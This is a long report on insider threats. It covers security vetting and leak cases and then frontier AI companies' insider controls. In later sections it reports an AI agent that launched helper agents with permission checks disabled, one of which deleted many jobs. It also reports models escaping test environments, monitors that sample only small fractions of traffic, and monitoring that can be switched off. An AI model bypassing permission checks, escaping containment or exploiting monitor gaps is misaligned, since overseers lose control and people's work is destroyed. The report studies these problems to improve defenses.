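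Martin and Mercer give a British account of the same steps. (Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security.) They separate pre-trust measures, such as vetting, from in-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential reporting lines, and add foundations that support both, such as governance and culture. In-trust measures matter because people change and their access grows. Staff who move to a new job often keep their old permissions because nobody cancels them. Martin and Mercer concede that many established practices have only limited evidence behind them.

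### Time, cost and an unfinished reform

Security clearances take a long time. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the fastest 90% of cases in the high-risk tier, which includes Top Secret, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in the first three months of 2026. That was down from 220 days the previous summer, but the council, a group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, has a target of 75 days. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that first-time Top Secret clearances took increasingly long between 2022 and 2025.

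Those averages leave out the slowest cases. When the council began counting every case, its average for the investigation stage alone rose from 67 days to 82 in the spring of 2026, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about seven months.

Agencies have paid over $5,000 for a Top Secret investigation in recent years, but the wait can cost far more. If an engineer earning $200,000 a year cannot do the job for 148 days, the employer pays about $81,000 in salary for that time. A preliminary decision based on a few quick checks can let some people start earlier. In spring 2026, these decisions took about 24 days in the high-risk tier.

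The reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018. Its main change is to replace rechecks every five or ten years with continuous vetting. Under a five-year cycle, an arrest or bankruptcy at a random time would go unreviewed for two and a half years on average. GAO, citing the council, reported that by 2025 the government had enrolled all its national security personnel in continuous vetting. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the investigations, stopped offering the old rechecks, with a few exceptions.

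Enrolment of other staff is further behind. By mid-2026 continuous vetting covered 54% of people in "nonsensitive public trust" jobs, which fall outside national security work. Agencies were supposed to have enrolled all of them by September 2025. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. It expects to enrol everyone by September 2028. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* describes repeated delays to a new computer system that was due to replace the old ones by 2019.

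Even a finished system would mainly detect events that leave a record, such as an arrest or a bad debt, so it would probably miss someone who quietly decides that the public ought to see a secret.

### Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she copied two databases of military reports, one from the war in Iraq and one from the war in Afghanistan. *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) transcribes the account she later read to a military court, in which she said she had "unlimited access" to both databases. The Army had trained her to keep backups, and its computers in Iraq kept crashing, so she saved the reports on rewritable discs, labelled them and left them openly in a conference room. On 8 January 2010 she put a disc in her pocket and took it to her quarters. She offered the material to the *Washington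 Post* and the *New York Times* without success, and on 3 February she uploaded it to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents.

Software that flags unusual copying might have missed Manning's, because copying was part of her job. Tighter limits on access would have helped more, since an analyst in eastern Baghdad had no obvious need for every report from Afghanistan. Manning also leaked about 250,000 American diplomatic cables from a State Department database that an officer had recommended by email to her whole section.

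Chelsea Manning told the court she had hoped to start a public debate about the wars. She also thought the reports lost their sensitivity within two or three days and stayed secret only because of the system that held them. As a defendant, she had good reason to present her motives well, and her statement also describes loneliness and a growing attachment to her WikiLeaks contact. But nothing in it suggests she acted for money or a foreign employer, so she was a contrarian insider. The court sentenced her to 35 years, and she served about seven.

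Edward Snowden was a contract systems administrator in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he took more than 1.5 million documents. He had passed a polygraph, and his background investigation had found only one negative item, which a counsellor's recommendation outweighed. His administrator's rights let him search colleagues' network drives. The committee also says he got some colleagues' login credentials by misleading them, in which case careless insiders helped a contrarian one.

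Snowden says he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance, and he has called the intelligence chief's testimony to Congress in March 2013 his "breaking point". But the House Intelligence Committee says he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, eight months before that testimony and shortly after a row with managers. It also found that most of the documents had nothing to do with privacy. It found no evidence that he had raised legal or moral concerns with any official, though he says he did.

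The committee presents Snowden as a disgruntled fabricator, but it did not interview him and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently deny the committee's conclusions. The dates are stronger evidence than the committee's account of his character. They show that the testimony can't have prompted him to start the downloads, but he could still have acted from both grievance and conviction. There were also serious grounds for some of his objections. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful, and Congress ended it.

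### The rules that followed

The White House's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) was the main response to Manning. It followed a seven-month review prompted by the WikiLeaks disclosures, according to SC Magazine's *White House order tackles insider threat post-WikiLeaks*. The order required every agency that uses classified computer networks to put a senior official in charge of protecting them, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and report each year on its compliance. A task force had a year to write minimum standards for these programmes, which were to include monitoring of what users do. The order also forbids the bodies it set up from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

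The standards came out in November 2012, according to DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*. Snowden had started downloading four months earlier and continued until May 2013, so his case provides little evidence of how well the standards work once agencies have adopted them.

NSA then drew up 40 measures of its own, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven that dealt with administrators and other users with special access rights. NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly, and had not effectively carried out the other three. It had not reduced the number of users with special access rights, although Snowden had relied on such rights. One of the partly completed measures required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. The inspectors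 found unlocked server racks in these rooms at three of the four sites they visited.

### Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

Jack Teixeira's case is a better test of the post-Manning rules because agencies had about a decade to apply them. He maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and got his Top Secret clearance in June 2021. The FBI believes he was posting secrets to a Discord group by February 2022, according to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). At first he typed out passages, but around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents he had taken home.

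He loosely fits the definition of a contrarian insider. He knew the rules and was not after money, but he seems to have wanted to show off to friends who liked talking about wars, a very different motive from Manning's.

Teixeira needed access to the network to repair it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. Many of his colleagues thought that anyone with a clearance and a login could look at whatever they found, and his unit had encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The need-to-know principle traditionally depends on the person who holds a document deciding whether to share it. On a shared network, people can open files without asking anyone, so the principle does little unless software enforces it. On night shifts, Teixeira's three-person crew could be alone in the building, and nothing controlled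 what they printed.

Colleagues noticed his behavior several times. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence reports and told his supervisor. On 15 September a colleague saw him copying from an intelligence report onto a sticky note and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. In October he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. On 30 January 2023 someone caught him reading intelligence again, after two orders to stop. This time security officials received an account, but it was much milder than what had happened and did not include the written records of the earlier incidents.

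The inspector general found that three people knew they had a duty to report him and deliberately did not. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". A proper report from any of the three could have shortened the leak by several months. A report about the sticky note would have come about four months before the photographs and seven months before his arrest.

These three worked in the same unit, where people shared the same worry, so having three possible reporters helped less than it might seem. Teixeira's background investigation had also found something negative that was not enough to deny him a clearance, and his unit never heard about it. The inspector general thought his supervisors might have acted sooner if they had known.

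The Air National Guard took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Teixeira pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Punishing supervisors who stay silent gives others a reason to speak up, but it doesn't make an overreaction to their reports less likely. A milder first response might help with that, such as removing someone's access for a week while an investigator looks at the logs.

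### Nuclear reliability and two-person control

The American armed forces' nuclear Personnel Reliability Program comes close to that milder response. It covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons and, like the military's biological programme, relies on certifying officials. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must tell these officials about anything that might affect a person's reliability, such as heavy drinking, a new prescription or a failing marriage. The official can return a suspended person to nuclear duties when the problem is over. Since a suspension need not imply misconduct, colleagues can, at least in principle, report a worry without feeling that they are ending a career.

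Under two-person control, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or in certain rooms. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In the launch centres for land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to turn both.

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking they were unarmed. The crew flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anybody noticed the mistake. Several teams in turn should have checked the missiles, but each skipped the check or did only part of it. Loyalty had little to do with the failure. The reliability programme could certify that these people were fit for nuclear work, but not that they would do the checks. Like Cymek's second inspectors, each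 team had reason to think that somebody had already checked.

Outsiders can defeat two-person control by coercing both people. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The robbers held both managers' families hostage, and no background check would have stopped either man from protecting his family. Prosecutors later accused one manager of being involved in the robbery, but the court acquitted him.

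### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan had disagreed about how many guards a nuclear site needs, but in 2014 they wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* together. The guide draws on many cases, including the Northern Bank case, to give nuclear managers ten lessons from other people's mistakes. Most of the lessons warn against assuming that a safeguard works.

Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear sites regard their staff as a carefully screened elite and can easily assume that traitors work somewhere else. In 1984 officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards away from India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. She refused for political reasons, and two of the guards killed her. The case is an uncomfortable model because the officials were suggesting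 that men be distrusted for their religion, and nearly all of those affected would have been loyal.

Defences against insiders may do little to stop someone who helps run them. Robert Hanssen, a counterintelligence specialist at the FBI, spied for Moscow until his arrest in 2001. He searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him, and he avoided job changes that would have required a polygraph. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about the defences against insiders should face the strictest review.

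They also warn against relying on any single device. In one study, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested, taking about five minutes each on average. Two insiders can also work together, as they did in about a tenth of the crimes in one database. A two-person rule is designed to stop the kind of crime that made up the rest.

Warning signs are common in hindsight. In a study of computer sabotage, 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. As with CERT's other sabotage cases, the figure leaves out people who worried a colleague but never committed sabotage. It still suggests that organisations often have the information and fail to act on it, as Teixeira's unit did.

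Several of the lessons are about carelessness. A Russian nuclear institute switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building kept triggering it, and all the staff knew. At Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences in 2012. Guards had stopped checking alarms after a new system began producing ten times as many false ones. John Deutch handled highly sensitive files on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA.

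Bunn and Sagan's guide classes Bruce Ivins as a "nonmalicious" insider because he probably meant to raise interest in his anthrax research, not to kill. That label is too generous, since he presumably knew anthrax could kill, and five people died. But they are right that screening for disloyalty misses people who do terrible things for what they consider a good cause.

The guide's remedies include rewarding staff who find weaknesses, dealing with grievances, and abolishing pointless rules. It quotes a security specialist who estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. That figure is a guess, but people who meet a few senseless rules may well start choosing which of the others to follow. The guide's last lesson is to prepare for failure as well as try to prevent it, because managers who call a site perfectly safe seldom rehearse how to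 respond to a failure.

### What the record of failures leaves out

Nobody can calculate a success rate for vetting and monitoring from the public record. A guide to worst practices collects failures on purpose, and the famous leaks are also failures. Successes are mostly secret, and, as with the laboratories' rules, nobody can count the people who were deterred. The record also omits spies who haven't been caught, who would make it look worse.

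PERSEREC counted 209 known spies over 69 years, or about three a year, in a country where millions of people have held clearances. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, only about one cleared person in 10,000 would become a spy in a given year. That shows nearly all cleared people can be trusted, but not whether vetting is the reason. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research by PERSEREC and others, concludes that efforts to reduce some kinds of insider threat have improved, but that significant gaps remain.

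According to the guide, insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This suggests that insiders are the weak point, but it is also what we would expect if fences and guards worked well against everyone else. The finding covers only successful thefts and does not measure how often insiders steal. Uranium also has to be physically removed from the building, whereas a hacker can take a file from another continent.

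Realistic tests could supply some of the missing evidence, but they are hard to run. A test that staff know is coming doesn't measure their normal behaviour, and a surprise test could get somebody shot. At Y-12, the company that supplied the guards earned bonuses for good results in mock attacks, and for years its managers told the guards beforehand which buildings the attackers would target.

### What the regime costs

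The House committee estimated that by 2016 the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage from Snowden's leak. That money would have paid for tens of thousands of Top Secret background investigations, although Snowden had passed one before the leak.

The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but it doesn't give a number. People with foreign relatives or complicated lives probably wait longest, and they may include the linguists and scientists an agency most needs.

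Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person or go too far. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nine months in solitary confinement after prosecutors accused him of taking secret weapons data. Lee said he had made backups to help him find consulting work. Nobody proved in court that he had spied for China, and the judge apologised for his treatment.

Agencies also classify too much. In 2004 a senior Pentagon official, Carol Haave, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Unnecessary secrets increase the number of people who need a clearance, and so the number who could leak the secrets that matter. They also encourage the belief, which Manning held, that a document's classification means very little.

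Employees and contractors may also become less willing to dissent. The House committee argues that the law would have protected Snowden if he had complained to Congress. The law it cites gave contractors a way to do that but did not itself forbid employers to retaliate, and Congress closed that gap for intelligence contractors only in 2018. Executive Order 13587 exempts lawful whistleblowing, but an employee who knows that software logs every search may still not look up the document that would support a complaint. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

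## What AI companies say they do about insiders

Frontier AI companies write mostly about limits on accounts, laptops and network traffic, whereas intelligence agencies put much of their effort into investigating people before trusting them. The companies' policies and risk reports are good evidence of what they have promised, and fairly good evidence of their failures, since few companies would invent an embarrassing one. They are weak evidence that a control works, because the people describing it usually also run it.

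### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic protects its stronger models under a standard called ASL-3, meant for models that could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. It classes insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and as basic otherwise.

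The distinction therefore depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the marketing department counts as a basic insider, while an engineer who can request temporary access counts as a sophisticated one. The exclusion covers the people who could most easily copy the weights, whether they are spies, contrarians or careless. Anthropic tries to stop them but doesn't claim that it would succeed.

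In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its policy the detailed list of required controls, which it had found too rigid, and began publishing risk reports. In the first report, it again excluded sophisticated insiders, defined as those who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to the relevant systems, and admitted that stopping them would take more security than it had achieved. They were still out of scope in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently has enough security to stop such insiders, though it can't inspect its competitors' defences.

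Anthropic's newer policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), contains a much stricter standard for insiders. It recommends that once models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, even malicious employees with the highest level of access get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers would probably need controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this wording.

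But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It promises to require a strong safety case along these lines, and to delay development if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also aims to follow the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In a tight race against competitors that ignored the recommendations, Anthropic could leave its chief executive unconstrained without breaking its own policy.

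### Whether partners' staff are insiders

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic was breaking version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run data centres that hold copies of Claude's weights, and the post argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could physically reach the machines if an executive approved.

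In the discussion that followed, someone from Anthropic replied that people at a partner with this kind of access also count as insiders, so the policy already excluded the threat. They pointed to CISA's definition, which includes vendors. The critic answered that ordinary readers take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider meaning would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, when readers had assumed 50 to 100. The reply was that the number of people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights is not in the thousands. The critic thought the question was who could get at the machines, whether or not they had permission to access the weights.

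The critic reads the policy more accurately, since it listed "internal employees" as a separate group. The particular threat is less convincing. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would think a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%, and another participant thought even that was absurd, since it would be a felony against a customer. But the size of the group matters whatever the motive. If each person had a one-in-10,000 chance (an invented figure) of taking the weights in a year, the yearly risk would be about 0.7% for 75 people and about 22% for 2,500.

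Anthropic's representative promised to push for a clearer definition. The February 2026 definition still doesn't specify whether an insider has to work for Anthropic, and corporate espionage is still in scope, so people could have the same argument again.

### Approvals and monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's February report describes ten notable controls on model weights. A second employee must approve requests for access. Limits on data transfer speed slow copying. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, two terabytes would take more than two days to copy, which gives someone time to notice. Employees' devices run only approved software, users of powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and a central system looks for unusual activity.

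All ten controls restrict or record what accounts and devices can do, and none involves checking a person's background. Version 2.2 had mentioned an insider-risk programme, so Anthropic may well vet people without describing how. It has also withheld part of its description of the approval rule, and by August it had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether employees choose their own approver or how often an approver refuses.

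Anthropic also monitors how its staff use AI internally. The main purpose is to catch models misbehaving, but the same records could reveal an employee misusing one. Coverage is very uneven, according to rud.is. One monitor reads all the reasoning from common agent software. Another checks 25% of the more consequential actions by coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% of the rest. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who made 100 forbidden requests would have about an 18% chance of having at least one checked, rising to about 86% for 1,000 requests. Human reviewers see about 50 cases a week.

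The monitoring can also be turned off in simple ways, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted report. In early 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

In one incident, an employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't check because nobody was logging that employee's use of AI. The employee looks like a careless insider, though whoever left the old instructions in place was arguably more careless. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the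 bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters.

### The contractors Anthropic had overlooked

The largest group of insiders in Anthropic's August report is the roughly 50,000 people at outside vendors who give feedback on its models. Only the vendors vet them. From May 2025 until April 2026, these people had about 133 million exchanges with models that ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also disabled the record of what the filters would have caught.

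Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate testing, the search flagged 62, none of which showed worrying misuse. Anthropic also argued that real progress towards a weapon would take weeks of repeated help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic raised its assessment of that earlier risk from very low to low. It deserves credit for the correction, but until then anyone who relied on the February report had an incomplete list of insiders.

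On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. The dates and the vendor setting suggest this is Anthropic's account of the Discord group's access. If so, the group needed a stolen key as well as a guessed address, and the flaw in the platform mattered at least as much as anyone's character.

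Better vetting would help only a little with a group this large. If one person in 10,000 wanted to misuse a model, the vendors would still employ about five such people.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other four developers said less about insiders in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's is the closest to Anthropic's. In it, OpenAI promised to limit sensitive access on the principle of least privilege. The company had already said in 2024 that more than one person must approve access to the storage for its research models' weights. OpenAI also says it runs an insider-risk programme.

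Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's levels to recommend protection at roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Because SL3 is the first level meant to stop deliberate insiders, Google could meet its recommendation for a model with dangerous biological knowledge without being able to stop a determined employee.

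Meta's February 2025 framework would restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and secure them as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is a large loophole, since cutting off researchers is expensive. In August 2025 xAI stated that its security was good enough to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. That would seem to include an employee acting alone, but it doesn't cover unapproved edits to a system prompt, which is how insiders are known to have caused trouble at xAI.

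None of the four frameworks or the Anthropic documents discussed here gives the number of people who can access model weights. That would be the most useful single figure for estimating insider risk, and publishing a rough one would help a thief very little.

### What outside standards ask for

RAND's 2024 study recommended that companies keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and run insider-threat programmes. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on reaching SL5, said in her conference talk *Security* that companies had not finished even the first of these by May 2025. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

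Lisa Thiergart also estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This is one expert's estimate, based on her contact with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old. It fits Anthropic's account reasonably well, since a company that can't promise to stop insiders with access to weights has not fully reached SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is aimed at a level far beyond SL3.

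The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about people. It calls for companies to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and to review at least every six months who may access unreleased weights. It also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have such access or might reasonably get it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The background checks wouldn't cover Anthropic's 50,000 feedback workers, who could use the models but had no access to the weights.

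California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a weak programme described honestly would satisfy that requirement.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

Most of these rules are about files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), considers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. An employee can give these away in a short conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. Limits on data transfer work well against the theft of a huge file, but they don't stop these leaks.

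Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways such knowledge could leak and proposed five levels of protection, organised mainly around compartmentation. The first two levels extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification and controls on insider risk. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some measures might need government help and years of preparation. RAND leaves companies to decide which secrets justify this level of protection.

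Thiergart thinks AI companies could not work under compartmentation as strict as the government's because they would lose too much productivity. She also considers American security clearances too slow for the industry and unsuited to a workforce with so many foreign citizens. RAND doesn't deny that strict compartmentation would reduce productivity, so the disagreement is partly about how much protection it would provide.

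Anthropic has begun to measure how much extreme security slows its work. Its *Previous goals* describes a prototype of how the company's main work would run under such security, including on networks cut off from the internet. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, though it had put little work into the accompanying physical security. It has not published how much the prototype slowed its researchers, which would help settle the argument.

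### Changes after the 2026 incidents

Starting in April 2026, before most of that year's testing incidents came to light, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Replacing standing access with temporary access helps because each request needs a reason and leaves a record. But by Anthropic's definition, someone who can request access is still a sophisticated insider, so the change may not have shrunk the group that Anthropic can't promise to stop.

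After the incidents, Anthropic began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Before each evaluation, testers should confirm that the environment is sealed, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the exercise has a solution, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look elsewhere. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. Irregular's tests went wrong in their configuration, and these rules make containment depend less on the person who configures the test.

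Besides setting new rules on who can stop a run, OpenAI tightened access to its weights after the Hugging Face incident. Tighter access would have done little to stop that incident, in which the models themselves got out, but it reduces the number of people who could cause a different one.

Anthropic now aims to have comprehensive records of its important development work by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It aims to finish a broader set of security improvements by July 2027. The company thinks its models could automate AI research as soon as early 2027, so the stricter standard for insiders could become relevant before the improvements are finished. Anthropic treats these plans as public goals rather than binding commitments.

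### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to work mostly from their own offices. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope.

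These evaluators are insiders by CISA's definition, and they have information useful to a thief, such as which monitoring a company can't rely on. They also have a second employer, whose computers can also be attacked. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and that, in a separate incident, attackers had probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets will attract more capable attackers.

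Evaluators' independence could also cause trouble if they want to publish an alarming finding and the company thinks the details are dangerous. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays. Agreeing on such terms beforehand is much better than handling disagreements through a messaging app and an investigation, as happened with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. For formal reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff. This rule protects reviewers' honesty but doesn't test whether they can keep secrets.

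### Checking what the companies say

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company reporting on itself. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating research and leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can ask for an outside review at any time. It did not ask for one for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should next time.

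In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions during Irregular's tests.

Anthropic promises to give its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading, and to keep an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. Sharing the reports this widely is in tension with the principle of least privilege, because the full version describes how to switch off the monitoring. The company has judged that this scrutiny is worth the extra risk. That seems reasonable for a report about monitoring, but it would not be for the model weights.

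An evaluator verifying a claim about access would need a list of the accounts that can reach the weights, including those at cloud providers, and logs showing which of them did. To verify the two-person rule, they would need a sample of requests, with the time each approver took and the number refused. If approvers never refuse a request, employees may be asking only for what they need, or nobody may be reading the requests. The evaluator could find out which by arranging for a few employees to submit requests that ought to fail. Monitoring also needs a test, such as having a staff volunteer try to copy a large decoy file on a date the security team doesn't know.

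## Which measures transfer to frontier AI companies

Laboratories and intelligence agencies have tried most of the measures an AI company might use against insiders. Some depend on powers or working conditions that a private company lacks, while others are easier to apply to software than to spores or paper files.

### How the settings differ

A careful inventory can reveal a theft of uranium, but not the copying of a model's weights, because copying leaves the original file intact. An AI company therefore has to look for theft in its records of who opened the file and how much data left the network.

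Researchers use models all day, whereas nuclear weapons spend most of their time in storage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists training, running, fine-tuning and studying the inner workings of a model as jobs that need direct access to weights. The draft standard would confine these jobs to sealed enclaves where only tested and signed code can run. Nobody could write code interactively there, which would be a big change for researchers used to altering a line and trying again.

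American security clearances generally go only to citizens, and many AI researchers come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign nationals is presumably lower. Companies don't publish that share.

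A government agency can search official records, and an applicant who deliberately lies on its forms commits a crime. Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues, and a candidate who lies to a company mainly risks losing the job. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's questionnaire, using sources a company can lawfully consult, but they call private vetting "inherently limited".

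AI companies also hire each other's staff. Few intelligence officers can resign and legally take a better-paid job with a rival service, but an AI researcher can, and will remember much of what they worked on. The SL5 draft would restrict what the people with the most access can do after leaving. However, California generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor, so for many companies these restrictions could cover little more than confidentiality.

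A large advantage for AI companies is that most of the work happens on their own computers. Software can block a command until a second person approves it, end someone's access at a set hour, and record every file they copy. Just Security recommends that companies also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate sensitive information that was never in a stored file. But logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and Anthropic's logs held evidence of break-ins for about three months before anyone looked.

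### Eight measures compared

In the table, "moderate" evidence means that experiments or several independent cases agree, and "weak" means that the support is mostly opinion or cases that could be explained in other ways. None of the eight measures has strong evidence, which would require a controlled comparison in a similar workplace.

| Measure | Insiders it addresses | Evidence | Main cost | Verdict |
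|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | All types | Moderate | Slower research | Transfers |
| Enforced second approval | Contrarian and lone malicious insiders, and some careless ones | Moderate | Low for rare actions, high for routine ones | Transfers with changes |
| Independent checks that a test environment is sealed | Careless | Moderate | Time before each test | Transfers |
| Prompt removal of contractors' access | Malicious and contrarian leavers | Moderate | Low | Transfers |
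| Vetting before hiring | Malicious | Weak | Delay and lost candidates | Transfers with changes |
| Continuous vetting and monitoring | Malicious, and some careless and contrarian | Weak for vetting, moderate for monitoring | Privacy, trust and staff time | Monitoring transfers with changes; continuous vetting does not |
| Compartmentation | All types, by limiting the damage | Weak | High, in slower research and missed warnings | Transfers with changes |
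| Protected routes for dissent, with authority to stop a run | Contrarian, and the company's own bad decisions | Weak | Interrupted tests | Transfers |

Reducing access works without anyone having to guess who is dangerous. A company can let most researchers use a model without letting them copy its weights, and grant permission to copy them for a day at a time. Temporary access has to be quick to get, though, or people will lend each other passwords. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released, such as versions without safeguards. That would disrupt fewer people, since fewer need those models. The essay also recommends asking staff what they want from a more secure workplace, because proposals that ignore them tend to fail.

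Requiring a second person's approval works best when few requests need it. If 200 people each make five requests a week and each request takes five minutes to read, the reading takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time jobs, and whoever does it will probably start skimming. If only ten requests a week need approval, the reading takes less than an hour. The SL5 draft suggests splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can act alone, and it cites standard advice to rotate approvers to make collusion harder. For operations on weights, at least one of the two would have to come from the most thoroughly vetted group.

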